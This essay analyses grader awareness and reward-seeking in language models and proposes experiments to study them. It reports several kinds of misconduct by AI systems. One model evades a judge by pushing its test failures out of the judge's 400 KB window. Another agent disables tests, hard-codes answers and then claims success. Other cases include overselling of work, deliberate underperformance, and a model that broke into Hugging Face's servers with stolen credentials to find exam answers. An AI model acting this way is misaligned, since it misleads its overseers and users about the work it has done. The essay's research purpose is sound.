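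It isn't always clear what should count as metagaming. If a task will obviously be graded, thinking about the grading may just be a way of working out what a good job would be. In one transcript, o3 had to say whether an enclosed benchmark question was part of a process developers use to oversee its behaviour. It tried to remember which dataset the question came from, which seems a sensible way to answer. The researchers accept that the concept needs a better definition. The growth in metagaming during training is more trustworthy than any single rate, because the same definition applied to the early and late versions of the model.

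### Grader awareness in Claude models

Anthropic has seen similar reasoning in its own models. For the May 2026 system card of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.1% of episodes, the model speculated about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent.

Some of the clearest examples come from tasks where the model operates ordinary software through a screen and the prompt doesn't mention grading. When asked to schedule a shop's social media post, the model listed the checks a grader would probably run on the hashtags. In another task, the user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might show an earlier date and didn't ask what the user meant. These tasks did contain clues that they weren't normal requests, such as a bare computer with one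 usable application or unusually wordy instructions.

The examples date from fairly early in training, and Anthropic saw no clear cases of the final model reasoning openly about graders. Grader awareness that the model leaves out of its chain of thought seems to be more common. Anthropic used its tool for translating internal activity into words on 50 random tokens from each of tens of thousands of episodes. In about 5% of episodes, it found signs of grader awareness that the prompt hadn't suggested and the model never wrote down.

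That figure could be too high or too low. The tool sometimes invents content, which would inflate it, but a sample of only 50 tokens could also miss real cases. If awareness of a grader showed up at one token in every 100, the sample would catch it in only about 40% of the affected episodes. Awareness that looked exploitative, meaning gaming the grader and not just expecting one, appeared in 0.5% of episodes, including some whose prompts did mention grading.

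Opus 4.8 nevertheless misreported its own work less often than earlier Claude models did. Anthropic concluded that the trend was worrying for future training but had not led to more unwanted behaviour. Anthropic asked another Claude model to review the assessment, and it objected that none of the evaluations specifically tested for gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that better measurements were desirable. Two months later, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8's successor, Claude Opus 5, had no new concerning alignment properties.

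For Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic compared coding tasks with a high and a low risk of models exploiting a language-model judge. In the high-risk tasks, a language model scores how the coding agent behaves, instead of a script checking whether the program works. Grader awareness was considerably more common in these tasks, and exploitative awareness occurred almost only there.

Within coding, awareness was greatest where judges did the scoring. This fits poorly with a simple division in which test scripts teach models to read their graders and judges teach them only habits. Those judges may apply different criteria to different tasks, in which case a model could earn more reward by working out the criteria for each task than by relying on any one habit. The card doesn't describe the criteria. Models may also have learned a habit that is triggered when they expect a judge, which the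 steering experiment didn't rule out.

### Recognising a graded episode

One explanation for the difference between coding tasks and conversation is that models recognise episodes that look graded and pursue the score in those. A graded episode typically has a self-contained task, a checkable result and no human user replying along the way. Most real conversations look different, so on this account models use the skills and show the fixed habits they learned in training, but don't pursue a score.

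The main evidence is a contrast between how models behave in tests and in everyday use. METR, which evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, but the model cheated so often that METR couldn't give it a meaningful score. In a cybersecurity exam in 2026, an OpenAI model used stolen credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. Yet some people who program with Sol every day say they have hardly ever seen it cheat. For example, Sol doesn't look for an answer key when they discuss software design, a task that has none.

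A model that treated every request as an exam would also be much less useful, because it would spend time and money on strategies that work in training but fail on a customer's computer. Sol instead gives good design advice, and each generation of models has given better advice than the last. If this improvement comes from training on graded coding tasks, the skill has carried over to conversation much more than the score-seeking has.

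The explanation fits the claim that varied quirks favour grader reading, since test scripts differ from task to task and judges of style probably don't. A model could therefore infer what its grader rewards when it recognises a graded task, and rely on habits otherwise. In the earlier algebra, the policy that earned the most reward was a similar mix that used habits for familiar graders and inference for new ones.

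But it's hard to see what would teach a model to stop pursuing the score in conversation. Every reinforcement learning episode ends in a score, including conversational ones. The goblin habit in OpenAI's models probably spread because nothing penalised it outside the Nerdy personality, and by the same logic score-seeking should spread to any setting where nothing penalises it. The hypothesis needs to explain why score-seeking doesn't spread to conversation. Real conversations may look so unlike training tasks that the model falls back on behaviour it learned earlier, or another part of training may reward different behaviour in conversation.

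The o3 results also cast doubt on the idea that recognising a grader is enough. o3 recognised both versions of the question-answering test as evaluations, but its reasoning about the evaluation increased in only one of them. OpenAI also steered o3 along an internal direction that should separate evaluations from deployment. On some tests, steering it either way removed its misaligned actions, so the researchers doubt that this is the distinction the model uses.

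A supporter of the graded-episode explanation could answer that "graded" and "evaluation" are different categories. An evaluator may want a test to look like real use and can keep changing its appearance. The designer of a training task has no such reason to disguise it, because the model needs to know what it should achieve. Graded tasks might therefore stay recognisable even as evaluations become more realistic. The distinction is reasonable, but the steering experiment didn't test it.

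One user's informal comparison comes closer. The user repeatedly had Claude models propose solutions, get a score from a language-model judge and try to raise it. The models focused too much on the score and found solutions that scored well but didn't do what the user wanted. The user then gave the models no scores and instead showed them the judge's rubric as a description of a good solution. The results were perhaps slightly worse by the judge's standard but much closer to what the user wanted.

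Without a score, the models may have approached the task differently, but they also lacked feedback. A model that sees a score for each of many attempts can find a judge's weaknesses by trial and error. A better comparison would give both groups the same information about their attempts, presented to one as a running score and to the other as comments from a colleague.

Anthropic found one case of this behaviour while monitoring internal use of Claude Opus 4.8. The software running the model used a language-model judge to read the last 400 kilobytes of the transcript and tell the model to keep going if there were failing tests. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind this message and decided that the judge was wrong to reject its solution. It then planned to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough output from passing tests to push the earlier failures out of the last 400 kilobytes.

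A fixed habit would not produce that plan, because the plan depended on how this particular judge worked. The episode is also evidence against the idea that models respond to language-model judges only with stock phrases. A stock phrase would not have been enough here, and the model looked for another approach that would work. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

### How much of everyday misbehaviour is habit?

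Researchers who see reward-seeking as a more general tendency reply that models adapt to what they believe their graders want, as the grader gap in o3 shows. Those who stress habits accept this result but disagree about what it implies for ordinary use.

Many programmers see cheating in their daily work. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, finds that current models oversell their work and leave difficult tasks unfinished, even after attempts to stop them. On the other view, these problems are also habits, because a model can readily agree that Greenblatt dislikes exaggerated reports of success and then write another one.

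As with the verbal tics, though, we would also expect a model to ignore a complaint if it believed its grader rewards exaggerated reports. A more direct test would be to change that belief, as Højmark and colleagues did, and then count exaggerated reports in realistic coding sessions.

The critics also point out that developers don't score technical work only with scripts. One model can write a rubric for a task and another can apply it, so developers can train models on open-ended problems such as software design. The critics regard this as standard practice, though developers disclose little about their mix of graders. If the critics are right, Sol may have learned design directly and may simply be giving the kind of answer its graders rewarded. Its good behaviour in design discussions would then be weaker evidence that skill spreads without score-seeking.

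Generated rubrics also complicate the claim about variation, because the criteria change with every prompt, as in RISE-RL, while any quirks of the judge stay the same. Training with a single judge might therefore teach a model both to study the task's criteria and to use the same reassuring phrases in every answer.

The two sides are closer than their exchanges suggest. Both accept that how strongly a model pursues reward depends on context, and that the pursuit is probably weaker in ordinary use than in tests. Neither regards reasoning about a grader as harmful in itself. In one of OpenAI's tests, o3 increasingly considered what would earn reward as training went on, but it took misaligned actions about as often at the end as at the start. OpenAI also found no sign that the model had adopted a malicious persona.

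People still disagree about how much weight to give personal experience. Those who hold conversations with a model and those who leave it to run overnight can give honest but opposite accounts of it. Neither group sees a representative sample, so more anecdotes from either are unlikely to settle the matter.

### Other differences between coding tasks and conversation

Coding tasks differ from conversations in more ways than their appearance, and some of these differences could produce the same split.

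An agent often works on a coding task for hours without human contact. Greenblatt runs agents this way on very difficult projects, and expects people who stay closely involved in ordinary software tasks to see fewer problems. In his experience, agents become more likely to cheat as they put more work into a task, although large tasks may lead to cheating for other reasons. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to get lazy and oversell its work after about 500,000 to 700,000 tokens. Another user left an agent to work until it had passed several hundred tests. The agent reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests as impossible and hard-coded answers for ten others.

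Long runs can't be the whole explanation for grader reasoning, because o3's metagaming grew even where the length of its reasoning didn't. They could still contribute to cheating. To test this, researchers could give agents the same job and the same scoring, and vary only how often a person checks in. If cheating fell sharply with frequent contact, even though the agent knew a script would decide its final score, that would favour the long-run explanation. If cheating depended on the presence of the score and not on the person, that would favour the graded-episode hypothesis.

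Another possibility is that developers train models on conversation after most of the coding tasks, or alternate between the two. In the conversational stage, people or language models might compare whole answers, including the record of what the agent did, and they can penalise conduct that a test script would miss. The model would then behave well in conversation because this training rewarded it, but would keep its earlier tendency to chase scores in coding.

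OpenAI's measurements before and after o3's safety training offer some indirect evidence. The table shows how often the model's written reasoning included metagaming in three tests.

| Test | After capabilities training | Released model |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying readings | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Deliberately underperforming on questions | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Later training can evidently reduce this reasoning greatly in one setting and hardly at all in another. Misaligned actions fell along with metagaming in the first test, from 95.2% to 0.7%, and rose along with it in the third, from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI doesn't know whether the model stopped thinking about oversight in the first test or only stopped writing about it. None of these tests is an ordinary conversation, so the figures don't show whether later training produced the calm behaviour that users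 see.

Comparing checkpoints in realistic conversations would test whether later training is the better explanation. It would be if a model chased scores in those conversations after its coding training and stopped after the conversational stage. Before its safety training, o3 almost never reasoned about oversight when it answered single questions about AI research, which counts mildly against this explanation. But those questions were few and rather vague, and they gave the model little opportunity to cheat.

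Conversational graders may also be too complex for a model to predict. A developer could start an episode in the middle of a real coding session and score it on a mixture of correctness, clarity, respect for the user's wishes and long-term usefulness. A model that can't predict the mixture would score best by helping the user sensibly. In the algebra of fixed habits and grader reading, this is the case where q is low, and inferences about the grader are so unreliable that acting on them scores lower than following a good default.

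To test this, researchers could make it obvious that a script or judge will score an episode while keeping the criteria hard to predict. The graded-episode hypothesis implies that the model would still pursue the score, whereas the complexity explanation implies that it would mostly just do the work. They could also reveal one crude criterion in an otherwise realistic session. If the model suddenly started trying to satisfy that criterion, this would suggest that it had behaved well before because it couldn't tell what would be rewarded.

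Difficulty may matter more than any of these. Suppose a program earns a reward of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails, and an attempt to cheat succeeds 60% of the time. On a task where honest work succeeds in 95% of attempts, cheating lowers the model's average reward by 0.35. If honest work succeeds in only 5% of attempts, cheating raises it by 0.55. Developers train models on problems near the limit of what the models can do, so honest work on coding tasks often has a low chance of success. Everyday requests are seldom that hard.

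The same argument applies to judges of style, which may be both uniform and easy to satisfy. If they are, a model has little left to gain from reasoning about them.

Some of the evidence suggests that models reason about graders because a task is hard, rather than because it looks like a test. Very simple Python problems look at least as much like exam questions as hard engineering tasks do, yet o3 hardly reasoned about oversight on them. Greenblatt's reports also involve tasks near the limit of what models can do. And a user who spent hours in an ordinary conversation with Claude Sonnet 5, working on a hard drive that wouldn't start, said its behaviour grew stranger and more desperate as the attempts failed.

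These observations establish little, because they come from a few people and from tasks that differed in other ways. An easy way to test the two explanations would be to give a model easy and hard versions of the same problem, each with and without a visible score. If difficulty causes the cheating, the model should cheat on the hard version even when nothing suggests it is being graded. The visible score should have the larger effect if the model cheats because a task looks graded, even on problems it could have solved honestly.
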